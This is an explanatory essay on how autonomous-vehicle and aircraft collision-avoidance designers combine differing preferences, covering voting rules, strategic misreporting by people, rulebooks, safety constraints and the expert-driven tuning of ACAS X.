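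Ranking designs by the sum, minimum or product of people's scores avoids Arrow's impossibility result by using comparisons that Arrow excluded. In a private car, the owner can decide. This violates the fifth condition, that no one person dictates the outcome, but usually nobody objects.

Voting gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that for two options, total utility is highest if each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. Between Balanced and Cautious, A's stake of 0.16 would then outweigh B's 0.08 and C's 0.05 combined. But these weights require comparing stakes between people, which voting was supposed to avoid.

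Majorities are more persuasive on matters of fact. If three people independently judge whether a gap is long enough to stop in, and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. This calculation is no reason to think that B and C are right about how much comfort is worth.

### When operators exaggerate

So far everyone has told the truth, but A can do better by claiming to care only about speed. A's reported scores become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and Brisk then has the highest sum, 1.99 to 1.96. By A's true scores, A gains 0.14, while B and C together lose 0.27.

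B can exaggerate too. If B alone claims to care only about safety, Cautious wins. If A and B both exaggerate, Balanced wins again, with 1.98 against 1.93 for each of the others. If C then also claims to care only about safety, Cautious wins, and the designer is now adding up weights that nobody holds.

Maximising the lowest score resists these particular lies, because a person's score for Balanced can't fall below 0.6 under any weights that sum to 1. The method would fail if people reported scores directly, since A could then claim that every style except Brisk is worth 0.

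The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, shows that the problem is general. Suppose a rule always picks one winner, can pick any of three or more options, accepts any ranking of the options and doesn't let one person decide every time. Then in some situation somebody can get a better result by lying about their ranking.

Allan Gibbard later extended this result to rules that use chance. One method that still gives riders no reason to lie is to pick a rider at random and follow that rider's wishes. In the taxi example, this would choose Brisk a third of the time and Cautious two-thirds, with an average total of 1.93. Getting honest answers this way would be 0.06 worse than always driving Balanced.

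Suppose the operators have single-peaked preferences and each chooses a position on a slider from 0 (brisk) to 10 (cautious). If the car uses the middle answer, nobody gains by lying. For example, if A wants 1, B wants 9 and C wants 8, the car uses 8, and A can't lower it by answering 0. If the car used the average instead, A could lower it from 6 to 5.7 by answering 0. The middle answer ignores how strongly A feels, so the designer gives up some total benefit in exchange for honest answers.

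Replacing the voting rule with a neural network doesn't remove the incentive to lie. An and Du describe networks that learn an aggregation rule from data, for example by maximising the total utility of simulated voters or the utility of the worst-off voter. Developers can search for profitable lies during training and penalise the rule for allowing them, but a weak search makes the rule seem harder to manipulate than it is. An and Du also report that networks can accurately predict the winners of a known voting rule and still violate the principles behind it when the mix of voters changes. A fleet operator who trained such a network on last year's riders would need to test it again on this year's.

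### Making honest demonstrations worthwhile

People can exaggerate their preferences through how they drive as well as what they say. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends cooperative inverse reinforcement learning from one person to several people with different rewards. The robot tries to maximise the sum of their rewards, but each person wants it to serve their own, so it is no longer in everyone's interest to teach it accurately.

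They study software that fits one maximum-entropy reward to everybody's demonstrations. Its behaviour matches the average feature values of those demonstrations, which tells a selfish demonstrator what to do:

best demonstration = N × (own ideal) − (sum of the others' demonstrations)

where N is the number of people. If B demonstrates 40 mph and A wants the car to do 50, A should demonstrate 60. When the ideal lie is physically impossible, A can look for the closest possible one, and Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can find it quickly. An earlier paper with the same title, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), tested this on a small grid. The second person's best demonstration was honest when the first person had similar tastes, but not when the first person wanted something quite different.

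The calculation requires A to know what the others will demonstrate. A fleet owner and a drivers' union negotiating over the same vehicles might know this, but strangers in a taxi won't.

The remedy Fickinger and colleagues propose is to collect demonstrations that matter to the people who give them. Each person then cares about

β × (reward from their own demonstration) + (reward from what the robot does later)

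where β is the importance of the demonstration relative to the robot's later behaviour. (This β is unrelated to the one in the Bradley-Terry model.) They prove that above a certain β, nobody gains by lying under any aggregation rule.

For example, suppose each of the three operators demonstrates by choosing a style for a ride they really take. A loses at least 0.14 on that ride by choosing any style other than Brisk, and can gain at most 0.30 on the shared one. A therefore can't gain overall by lying if β is above about 2.1. The threshold is 2.5 for B and 4 for C. C's is the highest because C's second choice is almost as good as the first, so C loses little by lying.

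A smaller β can still help. Fickinger and colleagues analyse a vote among three people over three options, where each person's utilities add up to 1 and ties are broken at random. If the other two people vote for a voter's second and third choices, an honest vote produces a three-way tie with an expected utility of 1/3, while switching to the second choice makes it win. Switching is better for the voter if the second choice has a utility above 1/3, which is true for a third of all possible utilities. If the vote is also a demonstration, so that the voter also receives the utility of the option they vote for, that share falls to a ninth with β = 1.

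They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016, as an example of what happens without such a cost. Pranksters got it to post racist comments within 24 hours and lost nothing by doing so.

The necessary β is hard to reach for a car. In the grid experiment, the second person became honest only above a β of about 100. Someone who drives for an hour to train a car they will use for ten years has a β far below 1. Collecting choices throughout the car's life would raise β. The choices should also be about riding in the car rather than driving it, because people often want a car to drive differently from the way they do.

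Even honest demonstrations show only a person's favourite. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the best option for a group may be nobody's favourite, as Balanced is here. They suggest a robot that lets people choose repeatedly but carries out only choices they haven't made before. A would ask for Brisk, then Balanced, then Cautious, and so reveal a full ranking. A ranking still doesn't show how strong A's preferences are. In the worst case, the best possible total can be larger than this method's total by a factor that grows roughly with √(M log M), where M is the number of options.

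### Comparing policies one criterion at a time

People may find it easier to say which of two cars is faster than which is better overall. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) builds a method on questions like the first, which compare options on one criterion at a time. For each pair of policies, the method uses the percentage of people who preferred the first policy on each criterion.

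The designer then specifies a target set, meaning all the lists that would be acceptable. In one of their examples, a policy needs at least 40% on both speed and comfort. In another it needs at least 30% on each and a combined total of 90 percentage points. The method looks for a random mix of policies, π, that stays as close as possible to the target set S against its toughest rival π′:

π* = argmin over π of [max over π′ of distance(P(π, π′), S)]

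Here P(π, π′) is the list of percentages. Bhatia and colleagues call π* the Blackwell winner, after the mathematician David Blackwell. Any weighted sum of the criteria corresponds to some target set, but some target sets produce a winner that no weighted sum would single out.

The method was tested on a simulated car with five policies. One was slow and kept right, one was fast and kept left, one was conservative, one steered towards other cars, and an opportunistic one kept to the centre lane and overtook. Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared every pair, saying which car was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash, and which they would choose overall.

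The conservative policy beat each of the other four overall, with 57% to 75% of the votes. It also won under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried. The researchers fixed two target sets before the data came in, and these gave two mixes that switched policy every 18 time steps. The first mix used all five policies, and the second was 65% opportunistic and 31% conservative.

Another 41 people compared the mixes with the original policies. The second mix beat the conservative policy with 66% of the votes (p = 0.03), but the first lost to it with 29%. So whether the method helped depended on the target set, which Bhatia and colleagues leave to the designer to choose. With two mixes to test, a p-value of 0.03 for the better one is fairly weak evidence.

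In the full results, given in the longer version, *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021), the second mix was almost level with the plain opportunistic policy, at 51%. The results also cast doubt on the method's assumption that a mix's result on any one criterion is the average of the results of the policies it combines. On that assumption, about 44% of people should have judged each mix more conservative than the conservative policy, but 71% said so of the second mix and 20% of the first. People may have been reacting to how the switching looked in particular clips, which the method doesn't model.

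The method also moves the disagreement between A, B and C to the choice of target set, without settling it. They would all agree that Brisk is fastest and that Cautious leaves the most room. They disagree about how much speed to give up for that room, and this still has to be decided to choose the target set.

### Learning each reward, then the mix

Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, keep each person's reward separate for longer. Their method has two stages:

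1. For each expert, one neural network learns to imitate the expert's demonstrations while another learns to tell the imitation from the original. This process yields a reward function for that expert.
2. The system starts with a probability distribution over ways of weighting those rewards. It trains a policy on the average weighting, shows someone two examples of the policy's behaviour, and updates the distribution from the answer with the Bradley-Terry model. Then it repeats the cycle.

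In a simulated delivery task, one agent demonstrated helping people and another demonstrated cleaning tiles. Both avoided breaking vases. Peschl and colleagues added a reward for deliveries, then simulated a person who wanted helping, cleaning and delivering in various proportions. After the simulated person answered 25 questions, most of the learned policies came close to the requested proportions.

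In a simulated emergency, MORAL and a system that learned a single reward from comparisons alone both saved nearly all of the six people, but MORAL spent 40 of the 75 time steps fighting the fire and the other system only 12. MORAL used 25 comparisons and the other system used 1,000, though MORAL also had 50 demonstrations and a ready-made reward for firefighting. No real people took part, and accuracy fell sharply when 10% of the answers were random.

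Learned rewards can differ greatly in scale, so MORAL divides each expert's reward by the total that a policy trained to imitate that expert earns under it. In the taxi example, this would divide A's scores by 0.77, B's by 0.76 and C's by 0.73. An equal mix would then pick Balanced, by 2.64 to 2.61, whereas stretching the scores picked Cautious. Peschl and colleagues rescale to keep the learning stable, but a designer who does the same is also making an interpersonal comparison.

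In the second stage, that comparison is explicit. Whoever answers "Balanced or Cautious?" for everyone in the taxi is deciding whether A's share of the weight is above or below 29%. MORAL requires one person to give these answers, and if that person is A, the car will drive Brisk.

Mixing protects whatever all the experts agree on. When Peschl and colleagues used only the two learned rewards and gave answers that favoured breaking vases, the agent still broke fewer as training went on, because neither reward gave it a reason to break them. Similarly, no mix of the operators' rewards would choose a style if all three preferred the same alternative. This protection covers only what the experts care about, and none of the three operators demonstrated any concern for cyclists.

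### Whose preferences count

Suppose the designer adds a cyclist who cares only about the safety margin. The totals become 2.36 for Brisk, 2.69 for Balanced and 2.86 for Cautious, so Cautious now has the highest total. Adding one person changed the result as much as replacing the sum with a vote did.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that technical design alone can't settle whose interests count. A system can work well and be easy to inspect, yet serve one group at another's expense. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to manage these conflicts over time, and that the people affected need a way to challenge the decisions. An and Du raise a similar open question about learned aggregation rules, asking who chooses the principles and weights and how others can contest them.

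Anyone who has seen the scores can get Balanced or Cautious by choosing a suitable rule, scale or list of people. The designer can at least avoid this by fixing and publishing all three before seeing the scores. A and the cyclist could then object to the method before they know which of them it favours.

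## Should safety be traded off at all?

The rules for combining preferences treated safety margin like any other feature, so a large enough gain in speed or comfort could outweigh a loss of safety. Many people would object to that. A designer can instead set a minimum safety margin that nobody's preferences can override, or rank safety above everything else so that speed and comfort only matter when options are equally safe.

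### Safety as one weighted feature

The best argument for giving safety a weight is that every car on the road carries some risk of a crash. A designer who lets the car drive has already traded some safety for travel, and a weight makes that trade explicit. Knox and colleagues argue that correct weights would not make a car reckless. A reward that counts fuel could in principle discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but a collision matters so much more than fuel that, with the right weights, the effect on collisions should be negligible.

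To check whether a reward has the right weights, they compare three outcomes: the car stays parked, completes its trip, or crashes halfway. If the reward ranks them in that sensible order, with the trip best and the crash worst, there is some probability p of completing the trip at which driving and staying parked score equally:

G(parked) = p × G(trip) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for an outcome, and p is the indifference point. If the car's probability of completing the trip is below p, leaving it parked has the higher expected reward. Human drivers make a similar judgement when they stay home in severe weather.

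Suppose staying parked scores 0, a 10 km trip scores 10 and a crash halfway scores −90. Then p is 0.9, so driving has the higher expected reward as long as fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. At that threshold, the car completes nine trips and half of another for each crash, which is 95 km. To require at least a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to score a crash at about −1,000,000.

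Knox and colleagues could apply the test to nine published driving rewards. Seven scored the crash above staying parked, so a car maximising them would set off even if a crash was certain. Even the strictest of the nine allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, but neither point could explain such a large gap.

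Some designers may keep the penalty for a crash low on purpose, because a learning algorithm that still drives badly may learn to stay parked if the penalty is too high. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty gradually as the driving improves.

Designers also have little guidance on how large the penalty should be. Abouelazm and colleagues found that safety standards such as ISO 26262 do not define safety in a form that designers can use in a reward function. Many designers pick a collision penalty by hand, and some make it depend on damage or impact speed. These reward functions penalise collisions but do not reward taking less risk.

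Learning the weight from passengers isn't a reliable alternative, because, as the near-miss example showed, tiny differences in their choices can change it substantially.

### Safety as a fixed limit

A designer who sets a limit has the car look for the best policy among those that are safe enough:

maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η

where J is the expected reward of policy π, D is its expected risk and η is the largest acceptable risk. This is called constrained optimisation.

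A safety limit can make the exact choice of weights matter much less. In the wet-road example, only speed weights between 0.40 and 0.46 gave the rider the right style in both conditions. Suppose the designer also requires a safety margin of at least 0.4. Brisk's margin falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in the rain, so the limit rules it out there whatever the weights are. Any speed weight above 0.40 then gives the rider the right style in both conditions.

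Limits also protect against mistakes in learning. Jeon and colleagues suggested restricting in advance how far a car's reward adapts to its users. They point out that a system with a wrong model of people can learn a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. A home robot might load the dishwasher badly as a result, but if a passenger misjudges gaps, a car could learn from them that small gaps are fine.

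In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) applied constrained optimisation to city driving. Their risk measure combines the chance of a collision with the harm it would do to people inside and outside the car. Dangerous moments are rare in recordings of real traffic, so the training software replays them more often than ordinary ones. Li and Okhrin report that the system reduced risk compared with other methods while still driving well.

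The training method brings a weight back in. The software maximises

J(π) − λ(D(π) − η)

and adjusts λ as it goes, raising it while the risk is above the limit and lowering it when the risk is below. So λ is a weight on safety, but the software finds it. The designer chooses η, which is easier to justify if it is in units that people can compare with human accident rates.

Constrained optimisation has weaknesses, though. Its limit applies to average risk, so a policy can meet it and still be dangerous on some trips. Once a policy is within the limit, making it safer brings no extra reward, so the car may use up all the permitted risk for a small gain in speed. And if a child runs into the road and every option exceeds the limit, the car can't use the limit alone to choose between them.

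### Safety as the top rule

Rulebooks deal with that last case. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe this method, which they used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule scores how badly an outcome breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. For collisions with people, the score could be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. A car that can't avoid hitting someone would then still brake as hard as it could.

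A rulebook ranks rules by priority, though it can leave some tied or unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, there is a higher-priority rule it breaks less badly. Suppose a car can't stop before an obstacle but can avoid it by crossing a double line. If the collision rule ranks above the rule about the line, the car crosses.

The best argument for this approach is that a car can adapt without trading off safety. Censi and colleagues suggest that a car could learn from local drivers how much room to leave around obstacles, while the rules that protect safety keep the highest priority. They write that even deliberately misleading data could not compromise safety under this arrangement. But that protection depends on how well the car predicts collisions. For example, a car that has learned to pass very close to parked vehicles doesn't break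 a collision rule until someone opens a door.

Chang and colleagues use a measure called the error value to score how badly a car breaks a rulebook. Each rule has a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules with lower priority, and the error value is the sum of the weights of the broken rules. In their example, "no collision" is the highest of four rules and has a weight of 2³ = 8. The next rule has a weight of 2² = 4, and the bottom two have a weight of 2⁰ = 1 each. A car that breaks "no collision" and "right clearance", one of the bottom two, has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9, while a car that breaks every rule except "no collision" has one of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

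The doubling ensures that each rule outweighs all the rules below it combined. If cars can only keep or break each rule, a strict order of priority is equivalent to a weighted sum with very unequal weights. If the degree of violation matters, the two are no longer equivalent, because under any finite weights a large enough gain in comfort could outweigh a tiny loss of safety, which strict priority never allows. The error value ignores degree, so it is the same for a scrape and a high-speed crash.

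### Do people rank the rules this way?

Chang and colleagues collected 19 driving rules. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to order these rules, so the researchers sorted them into groups and ranked the groups. They put the rules that directly affect safety first, followed by keeping to the road and the correct side, keeping extra distance, driving predictably, and taking precautions against possible future dangers.

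This is the fixed order that matched 80.9% of people's choices in the Reasonable Crowd data. Chang and colleagues had not fitted it to those data. Tuning details of the rules, such as how much clearance counts as enough, raised the figure to 81.8%. A random forest, a standard machine-learning model that needs training data, reached 82.3%.

Fitting the order to each scenario raised the match to about 86%, and the match was still 85.1% when only neighbouring groups could swap places. All of these rulebooks matched the crowd about as well as the typical annotator did.

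In the scenario where most people wanted the car to hold its course near pedestrians, the fitted order put predictable driving above extra clearance. Avoiding a collision stayed at the top in both orders. Chang and colleagues suggest that rules could distinguish between the car closing a gap and someone else closing it.

The wording of a rule can matter as well as its rank. The original "correct side of the road" rule required the whole car to be on the correct side. When Chang and colleagues required only the car's centre to be there, the rulebook ranked 69 pairs of videos differently and its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points.

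These results are good evidence that an order of priority can describe how people judge careful driving, but they are not evidence that people would always put safety above speed or comfort. Chang and colleagues left out the rules on progress and comfort because of limits in the data, and they kept the main safety rules at the top throughout.

### A tiny gain in safety against a long delay

Taken literally, strict priority means that a tiny gain in safety justifies any delay, or even not driving at all. Suppose the designer adds a style called Crawl, with values of 0.05 for speed, 0.91 for safety margin and 0.80 for comfort. Compared with Cautious, it gains 0.01 of safety margin but loses most of the speed and is no more comfortable. Under strict priority, the car would use Crawl because it has the largest safety margin. But A, B and C would all prefer Cautious, including B, who cares most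 about safety.

| How the car chooses | A rides | B rides | C rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rider's own weights | Brisk | Cautious | Cautious |
| Safety margin of at least 0.6, then the rider's weights | Balanced | Cautious | Cautious |
| Largest safety margin, then speed and comfort | Crawl | Crawl | Crawl |

Defenders of rulebooks can reply that a rule needs a threshold. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a measure of risk ρ and an acceptable level γ, and counts only the excess:

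violation = max(ρ − γ, 0)

All options below the threshold are equally acceptable under that rule, so the next rule decides between them. If every option is above the threshold, the car chooses the one that exceeds it by the least. Risk can be measured as an average, a worst case or something in between, such as CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes. These measures cover uncertainty about events on the road, not uncertainty about the reward.

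In one of Wongpiromsarn's examples, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches some pedestrians on the pavement. There is a 0.1% chance that one of them will step into the road whatever the car does, a further 0.9% chance that one will cross if the car slows down at all, and a 1% chance that one will cross only if it brakes hard. The rules, in order of priority, are to avoid hitting pedestrians, to stay in lane, and then to keep traffic moving and passengers comfortable, with neither of these last two ranked above the other.

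| Option | Chance of a collision | Speed at impact | Lower rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 15 m/s | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 13 m/s | Traffic flow, slightly |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | – | Traffic flow and comfort |
| Keep going, but move over 1 metre | 0 | – | Lane keeping |

If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car should keep going, since that option breaks no other rule. If the designer accepts no chance of a collision, the car should brake or move over, depending on whether it may go a metre outside the lane. Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely, because pedestrians may think the car is giving way. Slowing gently can still be the best choice for a designer who looks only at the worst case and sets the threshold between the two impact speeds.

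Wongpiromsarn concludes that no option is best under every measure and threshold. So thresholds answer the objection, but they do it by bringing back a trade-off, because whoever sets the threshold decides how much danger to pedestrians is acceptable in exchange for a smooth ride in the correct lane. The 0.1% figure is an illustration and would be far too high for a real car. A car that passed ten such groups a day would hit someone about once every 100 days.

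When rules have thresholds, priorities work much like limits. Wongpiromsarn notes that limiting the probability of a collision, and optimising performance within that limit, is a rulebook with two levels. A rulebook can also include the passenger's weights, because Censi and colleagues allow designers to merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. A designer could therefore give collision avoidance top priority, with a threshold, and let A, B and C set their own weights for speed and comfort at the level below.

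Finding the best policy under such a rulebook can be hard. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents a method that divides the possible policies into regions, calculates the lowest and highest risk possible in each, and discards regions that can't contain the best policy. It can stop at any time and report how far from the best its answer might be. The method requires a known limit on how quickly risk changes with the policy, which could be hard to establish for driving because a small change in steering can turn a near miss into a collision.

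Some designs let the car trade off safety only in part. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds the logarithms of a route's scores instead of the scores themselves. The logarithm of a score near zero is a very large negative number, so no amount of comfort can make up for an almost certain collision. However, the method averages the time-to-collision score, which measures how close the car comes to a crash, with progress and comfort before taking the logarithm. The car can therefore still trade some of its safety margin for speed.

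### Who may set the risk?

A passenger who chooses Brisk gets all of the time saved but bears only part of the danger. Li and Okhrin cite official figures of 7,522 pedestrians killed and more than 67,000 injured in the US in 2022. The passenger may be entitled to accept more risk to themselves, but the people on the pavement haven't agreed to any. The same concern applies to any driving mode that lets the owner choose smaller gaps.

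This is the strongest reason not to learn the weight on safety from passengers alone. A designer could split safety into two features, risk to the occupants and risk to everyone else, and let passengers influence only the first. The two won't always be separable, because one manoeuvre can affect both. *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (2023) notes that an autonomous shuttle's collision avoidance makes pedestrians more comfortable, but that sharp braking can make its riders uncomfortable and increase the shuttle's risk of being hit from behind.

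Putting safety first also doesn't settle whose safety comes first. Censi and colleagues describe a car that must either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions that are someone else's, so the car hits the obstacle. That seems reasonable here, but under strict priority the same order would have the car choose a deadly crash that was someone else's fault over a minor one that was its own. That would protect the manufacturer from liability by exposing the people in the crash to greater harm.

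Li and Okhrin describe an earlier planner that scores routes on several ethical principles, including keeping total risk low, protecting whoever is worst off, treating people equally, taking responsibility into account and capping the risk to any one person. The first two correspond to adding people's scores and maximising the lowest score, so a designer who weights the principles faces the same disagreements about aggregation. The cap protects a bystander most, because it applies however many passengers are in a hurry.

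Censi and colleagues think national regulations, based on public discussion, should ideally set the priorities between conflicting rules. This seems better than leaving the priorities to passengers or manufacturers, since regulators also answer to people who never ride in the car. Passengers could still choose their own balance of speed and comfort within those regulations.

Pedestrians can also shape the driving directly. In one experiment, 124 students moved a pedestrian across a simulated road and rated the safety of an approaching car's speed, position and steering from −3 to +3. The software used each set of ratings to choose the next car from 125 versions, all trained with an unlimited penalty for hitting the pedestrian. Over the first ten trials, the typical rating for position and steering rose from −1.33 to −0.66. It improved little after that and stayed on the unsafe side of the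 scale, while cars driven by people had a median rating of 1.67.

The students could judge how safe the car felt, but not how often it would hit someone. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a pedestrian might well feel safer when the car slows gently, even though slowing gently makes a collision more likely. A designer who uses pedestrians' ratings would need to check them against collision rates.

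## What have designers of real systems done about differing preferences?

A designer who has heard from A, B and C can build one car for all of them, offer a few settings, or fit a policy to each person. Aviation uses the first approach for collision avoidance, partly because two aircraft about to collide have to coordinate their maneuvers.

### One design for everyone: ACAS X

Large aircraft carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), the last protection when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. A traffic alert tells the pilots to look for another aircraft, and a resolution advisory tells them to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their advisories, so a pilot can't simply adjust one unit to suit their own preferences.

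TCAS uses hand-written rules. Its planned successor, ACAS X, derives its advice from a reward function made up mostly of penalties. The function heavily penalizes a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart in height when they lose horizontal separation. It applies a small penalty for each advisory and a harsher one for contradicting earlier advice, such as telling the pilot to climb and then, five seconds later, to descend. If the penalty for advisories is too low, the system prevents more collisions in simulation but alerts pilots too often to be useful.

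Lepird (2015), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, describes how the project used experts' preferences to set this trade-off. The method uses numerical penalties, which determine what the unit does, and weights, which determine how much each measured result, such as the rate of near-collisions, counts when the designers compare versions of the unit. Experts compared finished designs, and software inferred the weights from their answers. A search then looked for penalties that scored well under those weights, so nobody had to guess how large a penalty should be.

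Testing one set of penalties took about 20 minutes on 512 networked computers, so the search software fitted an approximation that was quick to compute to the results so far and used it to pick the next set to try.

To infer the weights, Lepird assumed that an expert draws a fresh set of weights for each answer from a bell curve around one average set, μ, and then picks whichever design scores higher:

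P(expert prefers design x to design y) = Φ(μ·(x − y) / s)

Here x and y are the two designs' scores on each metric, and s grows with the noise and with how different the designs are. Experts could also say they had no preference.

### What the experts' answers changed

Lepird first ran a small test with two penalties and two metrics, the rates of near-collisions and of advisories. The starting weights, which Lepird calls naive, were 0.990 and 0.010. After the search had produced 50 designs, an expert compared some of them, and the weights inferred from those comparisons were 0.508 and 0.492. The search then continued separately with each set of weights for another 50 designs. The starting weights led to designs that favored safety with little regard for the number of advisories, while the inferred weights led to designs closer to what the expert wanted.

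Lepird scored each metric against a target rate, so the new weights give the relative importance of missing each target. They don't mean that an alert is about as bad as a near-collision, because near-collisions are thousands of times rarer than alerts in these simulations and their target is correspondingly strict.

The main run tuned the eight most important penalties against twelve metrics and took several months. After several weeks of using weights chosen by intuition, the team showed five of the best designs to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the European air traffic research project SESAR, potential vendors and pilot associations. The team asked each group to compare the designs according to its own stake in the project.

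They also commented that metrics 1 and 2 were better than expected, that metrics 3 and 4 should improve even at the expense of the first two, and that metric 12 needed work. The software used only the comparisons, but the new weights were consistent with the comments.

| Metric | Weight before | Weight after | Average result before | Average result after | Change in result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
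| 1 | 0.0750 | 0.0540 | 0.00002567 | 0.00002566 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2250 | 0.0932 | 0.000002227 | 0.000002228 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.1225 | 0.1472 | 0.4977 | 0.4657 | −6% |
| 4 | 0.0350 | 0.0589 | 0.4643 | 0.4274 | −8% |
| 5 | 0.1050 | 0.0771 | 0.1097 | 0.1265 | +15% |
| 6 | 0.0175 | 0.1190 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | +3% |
| 7 | 0.0350 | 0.0385 | 0.0097 | 0.0129 | +33% |
| 8 | 0.0350 | 0.0448 | 0.0426 | 0.0295 | −31% |
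| 9 | 0.1700 | 0.0371 | 0.1356 | 0.1479 | +9% |
| 10 | 0.0300 | 0.0470 | 0.6461 | 0.6298 | −3% |
| 11 | 0.1000 | 0.0500 | 0.1264 | 0.0123 | −90% |
| 12 | 0.0500 | 0.2320 | 0.0147 | 0.0143 | −3% |

Lower is better for metrics 3, 4 and 12, and apparently for the rest. The three metrics the experts wanted to improve did improve, and metrics 1 and 2 hardly changed even though their combined weight had halved. The project's sponsors were pleased with the balance.

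The other rows are less consistent. Metric 6 got slightly worse although its weight rose nearly sevenfold, and metric 7 got a third worse although its weight rose a little. Metric 11 improved by 90% after its weight was halved, a result so different from the other rows that it may be a misprint. A weight evidently only loosely controls its own metric, because each penalty affects several metrics at once.

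Lepird warns that the improvements may not be due to the new weights. The second stage started from where the first had stopped, so the designs would probably have improved with the old weights too. A proper test would have repeated the second stage with the old weights, as the small test did, but the project lacked the resources.

Five designs are also very few for learning twelve weights. In Lepird's model, an answer depends only on the difference between two designs' scores, and all the differences among five designs can be calculated from four of those differences. Even unlimited answers about those five designs could therefore determine at most four combinations of the weights. The rest came from the designers' original intuition, which served as the starting assumption. The team later repeated the process several times, and new designs would have added information.

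The thesis doesn't name the twelve metrics. Lepird explains that the trade-offs are potentially sensitive and that the aim was to show the method "without putting our sponsor's priorities on public trial". Withholding the names may have made it easier for the sponsor to be frank, but it also prevents passengers, who bear the risk of a collision, from seeing which metrics were traded against each other.

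### Disagreement treated as noise

The FAA, vendors and pilots have different stakes, and the team asked each group to answer with its own in mind. But the model has only one average set of weights, so it pools their answers and treats every difference between the groups as noise. It also assumes that each departure from the average is independent, even if the pilots leaned the same way every time. A group that answered more questions would pull the average further towards its own view.

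Lepird then used only the average of the posterior, which is enough to maximise expected reward. But the average does not show whether the groups agreed, so the search could not guard against a design that one group would find very bad.

The team could have chosen a single shared design without doing this. They could have fitted weights to each group separately and checked which of the five designs each set of weights ranked first. If all the groups had favoured the same design, their disagreement wouldn't have affected the choice. Otherwise, the designers would have known that they were choosing between the groups.

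### Showing experts the alternatives

For traffic alerts, Lepird computed the Pareto front and let FAA experts choose from it instead of using weights. This was practical because traffic alerts are only warnings, which simulated pilots could ignore, so the software could record each encounter once and replay it with different alert settings. Replaying 100,000 encounters took 1.67 seconds on one computer, compared with about three minutes on a cluster of 64.

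The front showed the trade-off between two main goals, issuing few alerts and issuing few "surprise" advisories, which are those without a traffic alert at least six seconds earlier. ACAS X was worse than the old system, TCAS. It needed twice as many alerts to match TCAS on surprises, and it risked three times as many surprises when it matched TCAS on alerts.

The cause was an "and" in the program. The unit issued an alert only if giving no alert looked bad *and* some advisory looked nearly as good. When two aircraft flew straight at each other at the same height, giving no alert looked bad, but the unit couldn't yet determine which aircraft should climb, so every advisory looked worse and it gave none. Changing "and" to "or", as Lepird did, moved the whole front.

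The version the experts chose issued 1,056 alerts, compared with 1,224 for TCAS, and both had 13 surprises. Alerts that stopped and restarted fell from 31 to 11. No choice of weights could have produced this gain under the old logic. Designers should check whether a sacrifice is necessary before asking people which one they prefer.

### What became of ACAS X

The FAA's standard for ACAS Xa, the version for ordinary aeroplanes, took effect in February 2020. Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA, reported that nobody had yet applied for certification, although the agency had stopped accepting new TCAS applications in March 2022. SESAR contributed preferences about the weights in 2015, but this did not mean that Europe accepted the resulting system. The SESAR Joint Undertaking developed a separate framework for assessing whether ACAS Xa was acceptable there,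 and Europe did not yet allow the system in 2023.

Interest in ACAS X revived after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended making ACAS X compulsory on aircraft that must carry TCAS. The aviation news outlet The Air Current reported that the FAA had still not certified a commercial version. It also reported that ACAS X gives aeroplanes 65% fewer nuisance alerts and a 20% lower risk of collision than TCAS.

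If ACAS X produces both fewer alerts and fewer collisions than TCAS, someone who cares mostly about alerts and someone who cares mostly about collisions would both be better off with it. The two goals also conflict less than the penalties suggest. FAA figures show that only 65% of pilots comply with advisories to climb and 70% with advisories to descend, and studies indicate that pilots respond more often when there are fewer nuisance alerts.

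The Washington collision also involved a trade-off that designers could not adjust by changing the weights. Both TCAS and ACAS Xa switch off resolution advisories below 1,000 feet, and the aircraft collided at about 300 feet. The limit was set when the equipment could not distinguish aircraft in the air from those waiting on the ground. ACAS Xa's designers kept it so that the system would match what crews had learned on TCAS. Lowering the limit might prevent collisions near airports, but it could also cause sudden manoeuvres close to the ground.

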